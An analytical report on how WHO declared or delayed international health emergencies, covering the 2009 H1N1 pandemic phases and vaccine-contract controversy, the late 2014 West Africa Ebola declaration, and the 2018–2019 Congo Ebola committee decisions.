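| 27 April 2009 | in force | raised to 4 |
| 29 April 2009 | in force | raised to 5 |
| 11 June 2009 | in force | raised to 6 |
| 10 August 2010 | ended | post-pandemic period |

WHO itself blurred the distinction between its pandemic phases and the IHR. In 2009, Chan also consulted the Emergency Committee about the phases, although the IHR do not assign that subject to it. When she announced phase 6, in *World now at the start of influenza pandemic* (2009), she said that she had consulted the committee under IHR procedures and that "the scientific criteria for an influenza pandemic have been met". A listener could easily have concluded that she had declared the pandemic under the IHR. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament who became WHO's best-known critic, conflated the two systems when he wrote of "increasing phases of pandemic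 emergency".

WHO tried to explain that a higher phase did not mean a worse disease. On 9 June, its influenza chief, Keiji Fukuda, told reporters that phase 6 would only mean wider spread. Two days later, Chan called the pandemic moderate and said the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully. But WHO had never defined "moderate", and it used such words both for individual illness and for the pandemic as a whole. The Review Committee thought this added to the confusion. A scale that rises from 1 to 6 also looks like a measure of danger, and an explanation at a press conference was unlikely to correct that impression when WHO moved to the highest phase.

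### Did WHO change the definition of a pandemic?

Flynn's *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010) reported that some experts said WHO could declare a pandemic so early only because it had removed severity from its criteria in May 2009. This charge combines changes to two different texts.

Until 4 May 2009, a page on WHO's website described an influenza pandemic as causing epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". That day, WHO staff deleted the reference to severity without marking the change. A day later, they added that pandemics can be mild or severe. WHO said that the old wording described a pandemic of H5N1, an avian influenza virus that had killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, and that the web manager had found the mistake in a routine review. This is believable, because H5N1 had dominated pandemic planning for years. But the deletion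 came between the declarations of phase 5 and phase 6, when anyone who noticed it was bound to suspect that WHO was changing its description of a pandemic so that H1N1 would qualify.

The other text was the planning guidance, whose criteria for declaring a pandemic became looser between 1999 and 2009. Under the 1999 version, WHO would declare a pandemic once a new virus had spread to several countries with signs that "serious morbidity and mortality is likely in at least one segment of the population". The 2005 version mentioned severity only as one of several factors for distinguishing phases 3, 4 and 5, and the 2009 version left it out of the phases. The Review Committee concluded that WHO could reasonably claim never to have changed the definition, since no version explicitly made severity a required element. That is hard to reconcile with the 1999 sentence, which looks very much like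 a requirement.

WHO did not loosen them for H1N1, however. It began the last revision in November 2007, put a draft online for public comment in October and November 2008, and received more than 600 comments, all before the virus was known. The new virus might well have met the 1999 condition too, since it put young children and pregnant women at increased risk of severe illness.

### Vaccine contracts tied to phase 6

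The wording mattered because several European governments had what Flynn calls "sleeping contracts" with drug companies, which committed them to buy vaccine if WHO declared a pandemic. The Review Committee also accepted that phase 6 would trigger some of the manufacturers' advance-purchase agreements.

Such contracts, which reserved vaccine in advance, made sense for a government preparing for a disaster. Manufacturers cannot make a vaccine against a new influenza virus until the virus exists, and in 2009 the first doses were ready about 20 weeks after laboratories isolated it. Global production could cover only a fraction of the world's population, so a government that waited to see how dangerous the virus was risked finding that others had already bought the supply. WHO's announcement was a convenient trigger because it was public, had a definite date, and did not depend on the buyer or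 the seller.

Governments had tied spending to phase 6, which described where a virus was spreading but not how severe it was. While planners were thinking of H5N1, they could assume that a virus that spread worldwide would also kill a large share of the people it infected. H1N1 spread worldwide but caused mostly mild illness. Chan called the pandemic moderate when she announced phase 6, but contracts that depended only on the phase made no allowance for severity.

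Some countries bought more vaccine than they used. They had planned on two doses per person, which Flynn attributes to recommendations from drug companies, but trials showed that one dose was enough in most cases. By the time supplies were plentiful, people in some countries had also lost interest in getting vaccinated.

Poorer countries had the opposite problem. WHO asked manufacturers to reserve a tenth of their production for United Nations agencies to buy, but many could offer little because of their contracts with rich countries. WHO had planned to send 200 million donated doses to nearly 100 countries. The first became available only in late February 2010, and 78 million doses eventually reached 77 countries. The contracts contributed to this delay, as did slow negotiations over legal liability and the lack of a finished distribution plan in many of the receiving countries.

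### The critics' case

The political attack came mainly from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national parliamentarians from the council's then 47 member states. In December 2009, Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and member of the assembly, tabled a motion entitled "Faked pandemics". Flynn investigated for the assembly's health committee, which held two public hearings and sent him to WHO's headquarters in Geneva. On 24 June 2010, the assembly adopted *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), a resolution based on his work. Sixty of the 62 voting members supported it, according to IP-Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010).

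In announcing the vote on the resolution, PACE (2010) criticised a "waste of large sums of public money" and needless fear among Europeans, and claimed there was overwhelming evidence that WHO had vastly overrated the danger. It also blamed European Union agencies and national governments. Flynn went further in public, calling the vaccination campaign "placebo medicine on a large scale", as quoted in the PharmaTimes article *Pharma slammed over "the pandemic that never was"*.

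That last remark was weak, since the vaccine matched the virus well. Flynn's criticism of how WHO reached its decisions was much stronger. WHO's pandemic declaration committed governments to large purchases at taxpayers' expense, and WHO made it on the advice of a committee whose members it refused to name. It refused again when European parliamentarians asked for the names and the members' declarations of interest. The companies that made the vaccine were known to work closely with influenza experts. Even if every committee member was honest, nobody outside WHO could check.

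WHO finally published the committee members' names on 10 August 2010, which gave the critics some support. Five of the committee's 15 members and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, though WHO had judged none of these serious enough to exclude anyone.

In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the BMJ, a British medical journal, that experts who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on vaccines and antiviral drugs had also done paid work for companies that made such products, and that WHO had not disclosed these ties when it published the guidance. If these ties were a problem, the problem began before the Emergency Committee existed, because an expert with industry ties could have influenced what governments stockpiled long before anyone had to decide whether H1N1 had reached phase 6.

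Flynn also complained that WHO would not revise its assessment once the pandemic had proved milder than many had feared. Revising it was difficult because the phases were based on the amount and spread of influenza, so evidence that the virus was less deadly than expected gave WHO no reason to lower the phase.

### What the Review Committee cleared and what it faulted

Chan had proposed a review in January 2010, and WHO's Executive Board approved it. The Review Committee held its plenary meetings in public, heard critics including Flynn and the BMJ's editor, Fiona Godlee, and had access to WHO's internal documents. But Chan, the head of the organization under review, had convened the committee, and WHO's staff supplied its briefing notes. John Mackenzie, who had chaired the Emergency Committee, was at first a member of the Review Committee but had to resign.

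The Review Committee's main finding was "no evidence of malfeasance". It interviewed staff, advisers and drug companies, and found no sign that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. It also rejected the claim that WHO had hurried to phase 6. By 18 May, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom had each reported more than 100 cases. But at the World Health Assembly that month, several governments pleaded with WHO not to declare phase 6 until there was good evidence of sustained transmission in other countries, and Mackenzie said that he and his colleagues wanted to be absolutely certain. Chan waited until 11 June. By then, 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases, according to her *Statement to the press by WHO Director-General Dr Margaret Chan* (2009). Of the eight Emergency Committee members and one adviser who later answered the Review Committee's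 questions, some thought the announcement had come too late, and none thought it premature.

This is good evidence against the idea that WHO rushed the declaration to please vaccine makers, who would have gained from an earlier one. The visible pressure came from governments and was for delay. This is weaker evidence against the BMJ's criticism, because the timing of phase 6 is little guide to who shaped the 2004 guidance. The Review Committee also pointed out that no critic had produced direct evidence of commercial influence. But WHO had withheld the names that critics would have needed to look for such evidence, which weakens the committee's argument.

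The Review Committee argued for judging WHO by what it could have known in mid-2009. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those 58 died. Many of the patients were young. In August, scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States alone. Governments had to order vaccine well before anyone could rule out so many deaths. This reasoning supports the decision to prepare, but it does not settle whether every country needed two doses per person.

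Most of the faults the Review Committee found concerned openness and communication. It thought WHO should have named the Emergency Committee's members from the start, though it accepted that their discussions should remain confidential. WHO normally revealed an expert committee's membership after the committee had finished, which suited committees that met for a day but not one that sat for 15 months. Mackenzie, who had worked with WHO during SARS, defended the secrecy because he expected companies and governments to put enormous pressure on any members they could identify. His colleagues were divided, and five of the nine who replied to the Review Committee favoured disclosure.

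It also criticized Chan's consultation before phase 5. On 29 April she had spoken only to the Emergency Committee's chair, vice-chair and rapporteur, and the full committee was merely to be informed before the announcement. WHO had no clear procedure for handling conflicts of interest, no consistent measure of severity, and more phases than distinct responses. It cut back its press conferences after declaring phase 6, when the public most needed an explanation. In July 2009 critics began accusing WHO of favouring the drug industry, and WHO published its first reply in December.

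The committee thought that several other events since 2007 could have qualified as PHEICs, among them cholera in Haiti and polio in central Asia, both in 2010. WHO seemed to have set a rather high threshold for declaring one, contrary to the charge of a false alarm. The threshold was probably high because a declaration took so much work. Some observers later claimed that the attacks over H1N1 made WHO even more cautious when Ebola struck West Africa in 2014.

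### How many people died

Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths from the pandemic by August 2010. That count is not comparable with WHO's usual estimate at the time of 250,000 to 500,000 seasonal influenza deaths a year, which can make the pandemic look trivial. The count includes only people who had a positive test, and many people died without one, while the seasonal estimate covers all deaths that influenza causes, tested or not.

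Confirmed deaths were far below later estimates. In the United States, the president's advisers had set out a scenario with a midpoint of 60,000 deaths, which the Review Committee describes as five times the later estimate. That implies about 12,000 deaths in a country with less than a twentieth of the world's population, or nearly two-thirds of the confirmed total worldwide. In 2012, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that the virus caused about 284,000 respiratory and cardiovascular deaths worldwide in its first year, some 15 times the confirmed number, with a range from about 152,000 to 575,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to extrapolate to countries that had tested very few people.

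These estimates make it hard to argue that H1N1 was not a real pandemic. They also put its death toll close to that of an ordinary influenza year, which gives some support to people who thought the response excessive. However, this comparison does not account for age. In the United States, 87 percent of the dead were under 65, and the risk of death was seven times higher than in a typical influenza season for children and 12 times higher for working-age adults. H1N1 would therefore compare considerably worse with an ordinary year in years of life lost than in deaths.

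No death toll can settle the dispute over the declaration, though. Phase 6 required only that the virus had spread, which it had. A PHEIC depends on the risk at the time, and in April 2009 an unfamiliar influenza virus with an unknown death rate posed enough risk to justify one. The death toll matters more to the argument about vaccine purchases, but governments had to place their orders years before anyone could produce a reliable estimate. The death toll is irrelevant to whether WHO should have named its advisers.

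### What WHO changed afterwards

The Review Committee made 15 recommendations. It wanted WHO to do the following, among other things:

- name Emergency Committee members when it proposes to appoint them, with a chance for the public to comment;
- set clear rules on conflicts of interest and appoint an ethics officer;
- reduce the phases to perhaps three;
- measure the severity of influenza every year, so that it would have a tested method when the next pandemic came.

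It did not want severity to be part of the definition of a pandemic. That was sensible, because severity is hardest to measure in the first weeks and varies between countries, but it meant that governments would have to look at two pieces of information instead of one. WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response* records that in May 2011 the World Health Assembly urged member states to help carry out all 15 recommendations.

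WHO had already begun to date and track every change to its web pages in May 2009, after the deletion that caused so much trouble. For later Emergency Committees, it began publishing members' names while the committees were still at work. WHO still decides whether an interest is serious enough to exclude someone, but outsiders can now see who the members are and object.

In 2013, WHO's interim guidance *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management* replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. These describe the global situation, and the guidance advises governments to base their own measures on an assessment of the risk at home. Countries are no longer expected to do more whenever the global phase rises. They can scale back their response while the global phase is still "pandemic", or act before WHO announces a pandemic. However, WHO has no say over private contracts,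 and a government can still sign one that obliges it to buy vaccine on the day WHO declares a pandemic.

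## Ebola in West Africa, 2014: a declaration that came late

WHO announced the Ebola outbreak in West Africa on 23 March 2014, but its Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not declare a PHEIC until 8 August, 138 days later. Critics accused her of waiting too long, after the criticism in 2009 that she had raised a false alarm. People catch the Ebola virus from the body fluids of patients, living or dead, and it kills roughly 50 to 70 percent of those who fall ill. By the end of the epidemic in 2016, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported 28,616 confirmed, probable and suspected cases and 11,310 deaths, according to Kellerborg, Brouwer and van Baal's *Costs and benefits of early response in the Ebola virus disease outbreak* (2020).

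### From Guinea's first report to the declaration

Investigators later identified the first patient as an 18-month-old boy in Guinea who fell ill on 26 December 2013 (Barbarossa, Dénes and colleagues, 2015, *Transmission Dynamics and Final Epidemic Size of Ebola Virus Disease Outbreaks*). The virus killed almost 30 people before anyone recognized it. Much of what outsiders know about the following months comes from WHO emails and memos obtained by the Associated Press (AP), whose March 2015 investigation CBS News published as *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show*.

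| Date in 2014 | What happened | Toll at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March | WHO announces that Guinea has Ebola | almost 30 deaths |
| Early April | Liberia has reported its first case; a WHO spokesman says the outbreak is no different from earlier ones | 130 suspected and confirmed cases |
| Mid-April | An Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office asks headquarters for reinforcements | at least 100 deaths in Guinea |
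| Early June | Sierra Leone has reported cases since 26 May; WHO staff in Africa propose a PHEIC | more than 425 cases, a record for Ebola |
| 30 July | The president of Médecins Sans Frontières urges Chan to declare an emergency | – |
| 8 August | Chan declares a PHEIC | 1,711 cases, more than 930 deaths |

WHO's Africa director received a memo on 25 March that gave most of the reasons for alarm. The virus was new to Guinea, health workers were dying, and there were already reports of infections in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The virus had also reached Conakry, the capital. These facts give three "yes" answers to the four-question test in Annex 2, one more than a notification requires. The disease list and the test therefore did not hold up the declaration in 2014, and WHO knew about the outbreak months before it declared an emergency.

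They also largely meet the definition of a PHEIC, which requires only a risk of international spread. Chan said in 2015 that the first sign of a possible global emergency came in late July, when a consultant dying of Ebola flew from Liberia to Nigeria. By then the virus had been in three countries for two months. The flight may have changed how distant governments saw the danger, but the IHR do not distinguish between spread by air and over a land border.

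Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), an aid organization treating many of the patients, warned that the epidemic was spiralling out of control. WHO publicly contradicted it. Marc Poncin, who led MSF's work in Guinea, complained that WHO officials did so repeatedly, and said this pleased a government that did not want to frighten investors. By June MSF was appealing for help, according to *Projected Treatment Capacity Needs in Sierra Leone*. On 30 July Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, told Chan that Chan had the authority to declare the epidemic an emergency and needed to use it.

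WHO also had poor figures. Guinea's health ministry shared only confirmed cases and deaths, leaving out patients whom doctors suspected of having Ebola but had not tested. Pierre Formenty, one of WHO's leading Ebola experts, wrote in a trip report that officials did this to make the outbreak look smaller and reassure foreigners working in the country's mines. A Guinean government spokesman denied that officials had ever tried to hide the extent of the outbreak. Article 6 obliged Guinea to keep sending WHO case and death numbers, but a government that reports only laboratory-confirmed numbers can claim to have complied.

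### Nobody asked the committee until August

WHO had no Emergency Committee on Ebola until August, so the committee did not cause the delay. WHO announced on 5 August that it would convene one the next day, and Scoop's *Ebola* (2014) notes that this would be the committee's first discussion of the disease. According to WHO's statement on the declaration, the members met by teleconference on two afternoons, for ten hours in all. Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria took part in the opening session. The members advised that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and Chan declared one the following day.

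Chan had the committee's advice within two days of asking for it. WHO staff in Africa had proposed a declaration on 4 June, nine weeks before the committee first met. The Regulations set no deadline for convening a committee, and only the Director-General can convene one. Until she did, the experts on WHO's roster had no formal way to give an opinion on Ebola. Chan was legally free to ask them earlier, since their advice would not have bound her and the affected governments had no veto.

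### What WHO staff wrote to each other

In April, some staff had pressed for a different approach. Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, the expert in the Africa office, wrote to headquarters that many health workers at a hospital in Conakry had been exposed to the virus. He called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Another official, Stella Chungong, wanted a drastic change because new cases were appearing with no known source. Formenty's teams found patients all over Conakry with no known link to one another, which meant that part of the epidemic was going undetected.

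A scientist named Lucien Manga emailed the proposal of 4 June to Sylvie Briand, the head of WHO's department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, and asked for her advice. She answered the next day that a declaration would not help control the epidemic and might harm the countries involved. She thought other diplomatic means might work better for the time being.

On 10 June Briand sent Chan a memo with several colleagues, including Keiji Fukuda, who had explained the influenza phases to reporters in 2009. They told her that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. But they also warned that declaring an emergency, or even convening a committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act". They were thus advising her against consulting the experts who could say whether the risk of international spread made the outbreak a PHEIC.

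According to CBS News, officials worried in internal discussions that a declaration would anger the African governments involved, damage their economies, or interfere with that October's hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. New Saudi travel restrictions before the hajj would have caused political trouble in Guinea, where most people are Muslim. Only the economic worry is obviously connected to the Article 12 criteria, which include interference with international traffic but not a government's anger.

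WHO was also short of staff. At a meeting on 2 June the scientist Stephane Hugonnet warned that it was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) had made nearly 700 people ill, and WHO's outbreak department had shrunk by about a fifth in 2013. But Chan had declared a PHEIC over the spread of polio in May, so neither the workload nor a general dislike of declarations can fully explain the delay.

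According to CTV News, WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris said that political considerations "did not play a role" and that people had misinterpreted the documents. KFF's *WHO Denies Accusations It Delayed Declaring Ebola A Public Health Emergency* reports that she also called the charge categorically untrue. The published documents record only what Chan's advisers told her, not her own reasons, and she declined to be interviewed by the AP. Still, it is hard to see a warning about a "hostile act" as anything other than a political consideration.

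### Two panels and two remedies

In January 2015 WHO's Executive Board, which oversees its work, asked for an independent assessment. Chan appointed a panel of six outside experts, chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam. In May 2015 the panel still found it unclear why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress, 2015).

In its final report in July, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the PHEIC. A declaration can bring the Director-General into conflict with governments, and the panel wrote that the independence and courage this requires had been absent in the early months. The causes it named included WHO's reluctance to challenge governments, fear of economic harm to the affected countries, a lack of reliable data, and the criticism WHO had received over H1N1.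 These findings, from a panel Chan herself had appointed, largely contradict Harris's denial.

Experienced staff at headquarters and in Africa had sent warnings, but the panel was unsure whether these failed to reach senior leaders or the leaders did not recognize how serious they were. Senior officials wrote the memo of 10 June and addressed it to Chan, so warnings were probably reaching senior leaders from at least that date. The panel also thought that WHO's leaders had hoped to manage the crisis through diplomacy instead of expanding the emergency response, a view that closely fits Briand's email.

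Under the panel's proposals, the Director-General would still decide on a committee's advice, but WHO would convene the committee earlier, at a new intermediate level of alert, and keep a list of experts already cleared to serve. The panel also wanted deadlines for decisions, and wanted headquarters to support WHO's country representatives when governments challenged them. It regretted that governments had not fully carried out the recommendations of the 2011 review of H1N1. That review had proposed a $100 million crisis fund and an emergency health workforce, neither of which existed when Ebola arrived.

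A second panel, set up by Harvard's Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), wanted to take the decision away from the Director-General. *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, November 2015) recommended that a standing emergency committee, "transparent and politically protected", declare emergencies instead. It also proposed that WHO praise governments that shared information quickly and publish lists of those that delayed, and that funders compensate countries for economic losses. Several states had raised the idea of compensation in 2004 without success.

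A standing committee would not have needed an invitation from Chan to meet, and that was the step at which the process stalled in 2014. It would still have relied on WHO's staff for information and on Guinea for its count of cases. Its members might also have shared Briand's doubts, which many people with experience of poor countries would take seriously. The Stocking panel's plan was easier to adopt, but it still let the Director-General decide when to begin, so its effect would have depended heavily on whether the deadlines had any force.

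Gostin's *Toward a Common Secure Future* compares these two reports with those of two other commissions on Ebola. All four commissions recommended stronger national health systems, a stronger emergency operation at WHO, and more research and development. Gostin's summary of their shared recommendations does not include moving the power to declare an emergency, although he had served on the Harvard–LSHTM panel. Governments have since left that power with the Director-General.

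### WHO's defence

Until 2014 every Ebola outbreak had been small enough to contain. The largest, in Uganda in 2000, had infected 425 people. In early April, WHO spokesman Gregory Hartl relied on this record when he told reporters that the outbreak was no different from previous ones. On Twitter he asked whether anyone wanted to disrupt the economic life of a region because of 130 suspected and confirmed cases. Chan said afterwards that the disease had been "unexpected and unfamiliar to everyone".

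The comparison with earlier outbreaks was a reasonable starting point in March, though WHO's own staff already had grounds to doubt it, and WHO itself called the outbreak unprecedented at a press conference in April. By early June the comparison was a weak defence, because there were more cases than in Uganda, they were in three countries and a capital city, and previous outbreaks gave no basis for predicting how this one would end.

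WHO also argued that people confuse a declaration with an operational response. It told the AP that it had begun a strong response as soon as it learned that the disease was Ebola, and it did send doctors, laboratory experts and logisticians. WHO was right about the law, since declaring a PHEIC releases no money and gives the Director-General no staff. WHO also had no central emergency fund. Yet one leaked WHO document described a declaration as something that "mobilizes foreign aid and action", so at least some people at WHO expected more from it than the legal text provides.

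Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's work on Ebola, said the declaration had mainly made other countries afraid. They restricted travel instead of sending people and money. Briand told the AP that a declaration was "sort of a death warrant" for a developing country. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm compared this reasoning to not calling the fire department for fear that the trucks would cause a disturbance.

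Osterholm's comparison assumes that help follows a declaration. Aylward argued that a declaration brings restrictions more reliably than it brings help. This is plausible, because closing a border is quicker and cheaper than staffing a hospital, and more than 40 countries did impose measures beyond what WHO had recommended. But countries could impose such measures after a declaration in August as easily as after one in June, and waiting gave the virus two more months to spread. Aylward's argument is therefore a better case for never declaring a PHEIC over Ebola than for declaring one late.

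### Would an earlier declaration have saved lives?

Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor who had represented it in the Democratic Republic of the Congo during an Ebola outbreak in 2008, told the AP that an earlier alarm would have saved lives. That is true only if an earlier declaration would have brought treatment and safe burials sooner, and if having them sooner would have prevented deaths. There is good evidence for the second condition and much less for the first.

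Kellerborg and colleagues estimated what an earlier response would have achieved in Sierra Leone. Their model divides each district's population into groups, such as people who can still catch the virus, are infectious or are in hospital, and calculates how many move from one group to another. They fitted it to the weekly case reports and then simulated earlier starts to the response. In the simulations, starting four weeks earlier prevented 10,257 cases and 8,835 deaths, and cut the loss of health by about half. These estimates are very uncertain. In the middle half of the simulations, the number of deaths prevented ranged from 3,766 to 16,316.

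The number of prevented cases is larger than the 8,609 reported cases in the model's version of the actual epidemic because the model also includes unreported cases. The paper is inconsistent about how many cases went unreported. Its table of assumptions lists 83 percent of cases as reported, but its discussion refers to two and a half unreported cases for every reported one. The absolute numbers are therefore less reliable than the finding that acting four weeks earlier would have cut the damage by about half.

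Other models point in the same direction:

- Barbarossa and colleagues found that a delay of five weeks could roughly double the number of cases across the region.
- Researchers whose work LSHTM publicized looked only at treatment beds in Sierra Leone and estimated that opening them a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500 cases.
- In *Predicting the extinction of Ebola spreading in Liberia due to mitigation strategies*, bringing forward the measures of August 2014 by one month ended Liberia's epidemic three months sooner.
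- A model by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which *Ebola in West Africa* describes, had the peak number of cases in Liberia roughly tripling with each month of delay.

None of these models includes a declaration. In the model by Kellerborg and colleagues, the response begins on 1 October 2014, when a new United Nations mission started work. That was 54 days after Chan declared the PHEIC. Anyone who quotes their figure as the effect of the late declaration assumes that if the declaration had come four weeks earlier, everything after it would have too.

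The models also simplify the response. Barbarossa and colleagues assumed, when comparing starting dates, that every measure took full effect at once. Kellerborg and colleagues attributed the whole decline in transmission after 1 October to the response, although people were also changing their behaviour. In Kailahun and Kenema, two districts that the epidemic hit early, cases were falling before that date. Barbarossa and colleagues attributed 69 percent of cases to funerals, where mourners touched the body. Burial teams can reduce these infections, but families have to accept them, and a declaration in Geneva does little to persuade families in Guinean villages.

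Help increased after the declaration, but not immediately. *Harnessing Case Isolation and Ring Vaccination to Control Ebola* dates the expansion of control measures to 5 September in Liberia and 8 October in Sierra Leone, four weeks and almost nine weeks after the PHEIC. In mid-September President Obama promised 3,000 troops, and on 19 September the UN Secretary-General set up the new mission. By the end of the year the US Congress had agreed to 5.4 billion dollars in emergency funding, according to *Between Securitisation and Neglect*. WHO reconvened the committee on 22 October, ahead of schedule, because cases were still increasing in all three countries.

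The declaration may have contributed to these decisions, but there are other explanations. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines* attributes the mobilization to the realization that Ebola could easily spread beyond Africa. The CDC's account gives much of the credit to the agency's own forecasts, which were based on the rapid spread of the virus through August. In early June, when there were about a quarter as many cases as on the day of the declaration, there would have been less fear and the forecasts would have been less alarming. A PHEIC declared then might have brought a smaller or slower response.

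Some of the help, including the American field hospitals, also came too late to explain the decline in Liberia. New cases there began to fall in mid-September, at about the time Obama made his promise, and US Marines were still arriving near Monrovia on 9 October.

Still, an earlier declaration could have mattered even if it had sped up the response only a little. In the model by Kellerborg and colleagues, starting the response one day earlier prevents about 500 cases in Sierra Leone alone. By that estimate, a declaration in June that brought the response forward by only a week would have prevented roughly 3,000. The Stocking panel also found a more direct link than foreign aid. WHO was late to activate its own emergency policies and procedures because of its judgments about whether to declare a PHEIC. The delay therefore probably led to more deaths, though nobody can responsibly say how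 many. Only about 6 percent of the epidemic's eventual cases had been reported when Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, so most could still have been prevented, but the declaration by itself did not prevent them.

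## Ebola in eastern Congo, 2018–2019: a committee that refused three times

In 2014 Margaret Chan did not consult an Emergency Committee about Ebola until the epidemic was out of control. Her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, consulted one much sooner in the 2018 outbreak, but it advised him three times against declaring a PHEIC, and he accepted its advice each time. He declared one on 17 July 2019, 350 days after the Democratic Republic of the Congo notified WHO of the outbreak on 1 August 2018.

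The virus was spreading in North Kivu and Ituri, two eastern provinces near Uganda and Rwanda where dozens of rebel groups were active. Armed attacks repeatedly stopped contact tracing, and many residents distrusted the health teams. But responders had an experimental vaccine, which they gave to each patient's contacts and to the contacts of those contacts. A large response was under way throughout the time the committee was advising against declaring an international emergency.

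| Meeting | Cases and deaths | Where the virus was | Advice | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | 216 cases, 139 deaths | North Kivu and Ituri | do not declare | the response was strong and moving fast |
| 12 April 2019 | 1,206 cases, 764 deaths | the same two provinces | do not declare | a declaration had "no added benefit" |
| 14 June 2019 | over 2,100 cases, at least 1,346 deaths | also Uganda | do not declare | temporary recommendations would not improve the response |
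| 17 July 2019 | 2,522 cases, 1,698 deaths | also the city of Goma | declare | the outbreak required a coordinated international response |

### October and April

The committee gave little explanation in October. WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018) lists worrying facts, such as new cases with no known link to earlier ones and about eight major security incidents around Beni in eight weeks. It also lists encouraging facts, but connects neither list to the definition of a PHEIC. WHO rated the risk of spread as very high within the country and the region, and low worldwide. According to the next day's WHO *Disease Outbreak News*, the committee's advice was based primarily on the strength and tempo of the response.

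A good response might be relevant if it meant that Congo could manage without other countries, but the committee did not think it could. The committee wanted the entire international community to support the response and warned that the situation would probably deteriorate significantly unless the work intensified.

By February several specialists in global health law had called on Tedros to reconvene the committee and let states, the United Nations and charities submit evidence to it (Gostin, Phelan and colleagues, 2019, *Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*). He reconvened it in April, after a week with a record number of new cases. By then Congo's health ministry had counted 1,206 cases and 764 deaths, according to a news report reposted as *Congo Ebola outbreak not a public health emergency of international concern* (2019).

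The members voted almost unanimously against a declaration, Healio's *WHO says Ebola outbreak still not an international health emergency* (2019) reports. CIDRAP's *WHO experts* quotes two reasons from the committee's chair, the Swiss epidemiologist Robert Steffen: the outbreak had not spread internationally over many months, and a PHEIC would bring no added benefit because WHO and its partners were already doing excellent work.

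Neither reason fits the legal definition well. An event need only pose a risk to other states through international spread, and the committee described the risk of regional spread as very high in WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019). The definition also does not mention the benefit of declaring an emergency. The members may have felt that eight months without an exported case showed the risk was smaller than WHO's rating implied, which would have been a legitimate argument, but they did not make it.

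### June: Ebola crosses into Uganda

On 9 June a family travelled from Congo to Uganda after attending the burial of a grandfather who had died of Ebola. A five-year-old boy and his grandmother died in Uganda, and his three-year-old brother tested positive. These were Uganda's first confirmed cases of the outbreak, and they meant that Steffen's point about international spread no longer held.

The committee met on 14 June under an acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, who had led the experts that redesigned Annex 2 in 2005. Ugandan officials had found the patients quickly, and new cases in Congo had been falling for five weeks. According to WHO's June statement, the members accepted that the Ugandan cases counted as international spread and called the outbreak an extraordinary event that carried a risk of further spread. They still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria, because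 formal temporary recommendations would not enhance the response.

Aavitsland was blunter with reporters. He said that there was "nothing to gain" from declaring a PHEIC but "potentially a lot to lose", and that this was an emergency in Congo and not a global one. Journalists often call a PHEIC a "global health emergency", but the Regulations set a lower bar than that, and Ebola had already reached a second country.

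WHO's lawyers briefed the members on the definition before they deliberated. WHO's June statement describes the definition as covering an event that "requires" a coordinated international response, omitting the word "potentially", which appears in the July statement. The omission may have mattered if the briefing used the same wording, because "potentially" makes the criterion much easier to meet, and this was the criterion the outbreak supposedly failed. But WHO may just have summarized the briefing carelessly, and no one outside the meeting can tell which wording the members heard.

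Tedros accepted the advice and said the outbreak was still very much an emergency for the families affected. The *Lancet* editorial *The politics of PHEIC* (2019) described the general reaction as mostly surprise.

### July: a bus passenger in Goma

A month later a pastor with Ebola took a bus from Beni to Goma. The city had almost two million people and an international airport, and about 15,000 people crossed between it and Rwanda every day. The pastor was not on any list of known contacts and, according to Congolese officials, used several false names on the way. The bus broke down, and he went on to a health facility by motorcycle taxi or similar transport. Staff there diagnosed him within an hour of his arrival. He later died.

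The committee met again on 17 July and advised that the conditions for a PHEIC were now met. Besides the case in Goma, WHO's July statement gives several other reasons for concern:

- a Congolese trader had travelled to Uganda and back shortly before dying of Ebola;
- the virus had returned to Beni, which had earlier seeded outbreaks elsewhere;
- attackers had murdered two community health workers;
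- other countries had still not provided enough money, staff or technical help.

Cases and deaths had also more than doubled since April. *Ebola Public Health Emergency of International Concern, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019), a note from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, gives 2,522 cases and 1,698 deaths by 16 July.

The case in Goma made the outbreak more dangerous, but it is an odd legal basis for the committee's change of mind. Unlike the family in June, the pastor had not taken the virus into a new country, because Goma is in Congo. No one in the city had caught it from him by the time the committee met. WHO still rated the risk as very high in the region and low worldwide, as it had in June and the previous October. In June the committee had already considered the outbreak extraordinary and likely enough to spread abroad, so the only criterion on which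 it changed its mind was the need for a coordinated response. Its clearest evidence for that need was the lack of outside help, which was not new either. In June the committee had said it was "deeply disappointed" with the funding, when WHO was $54 million short of the $98 million that the response needed through July.

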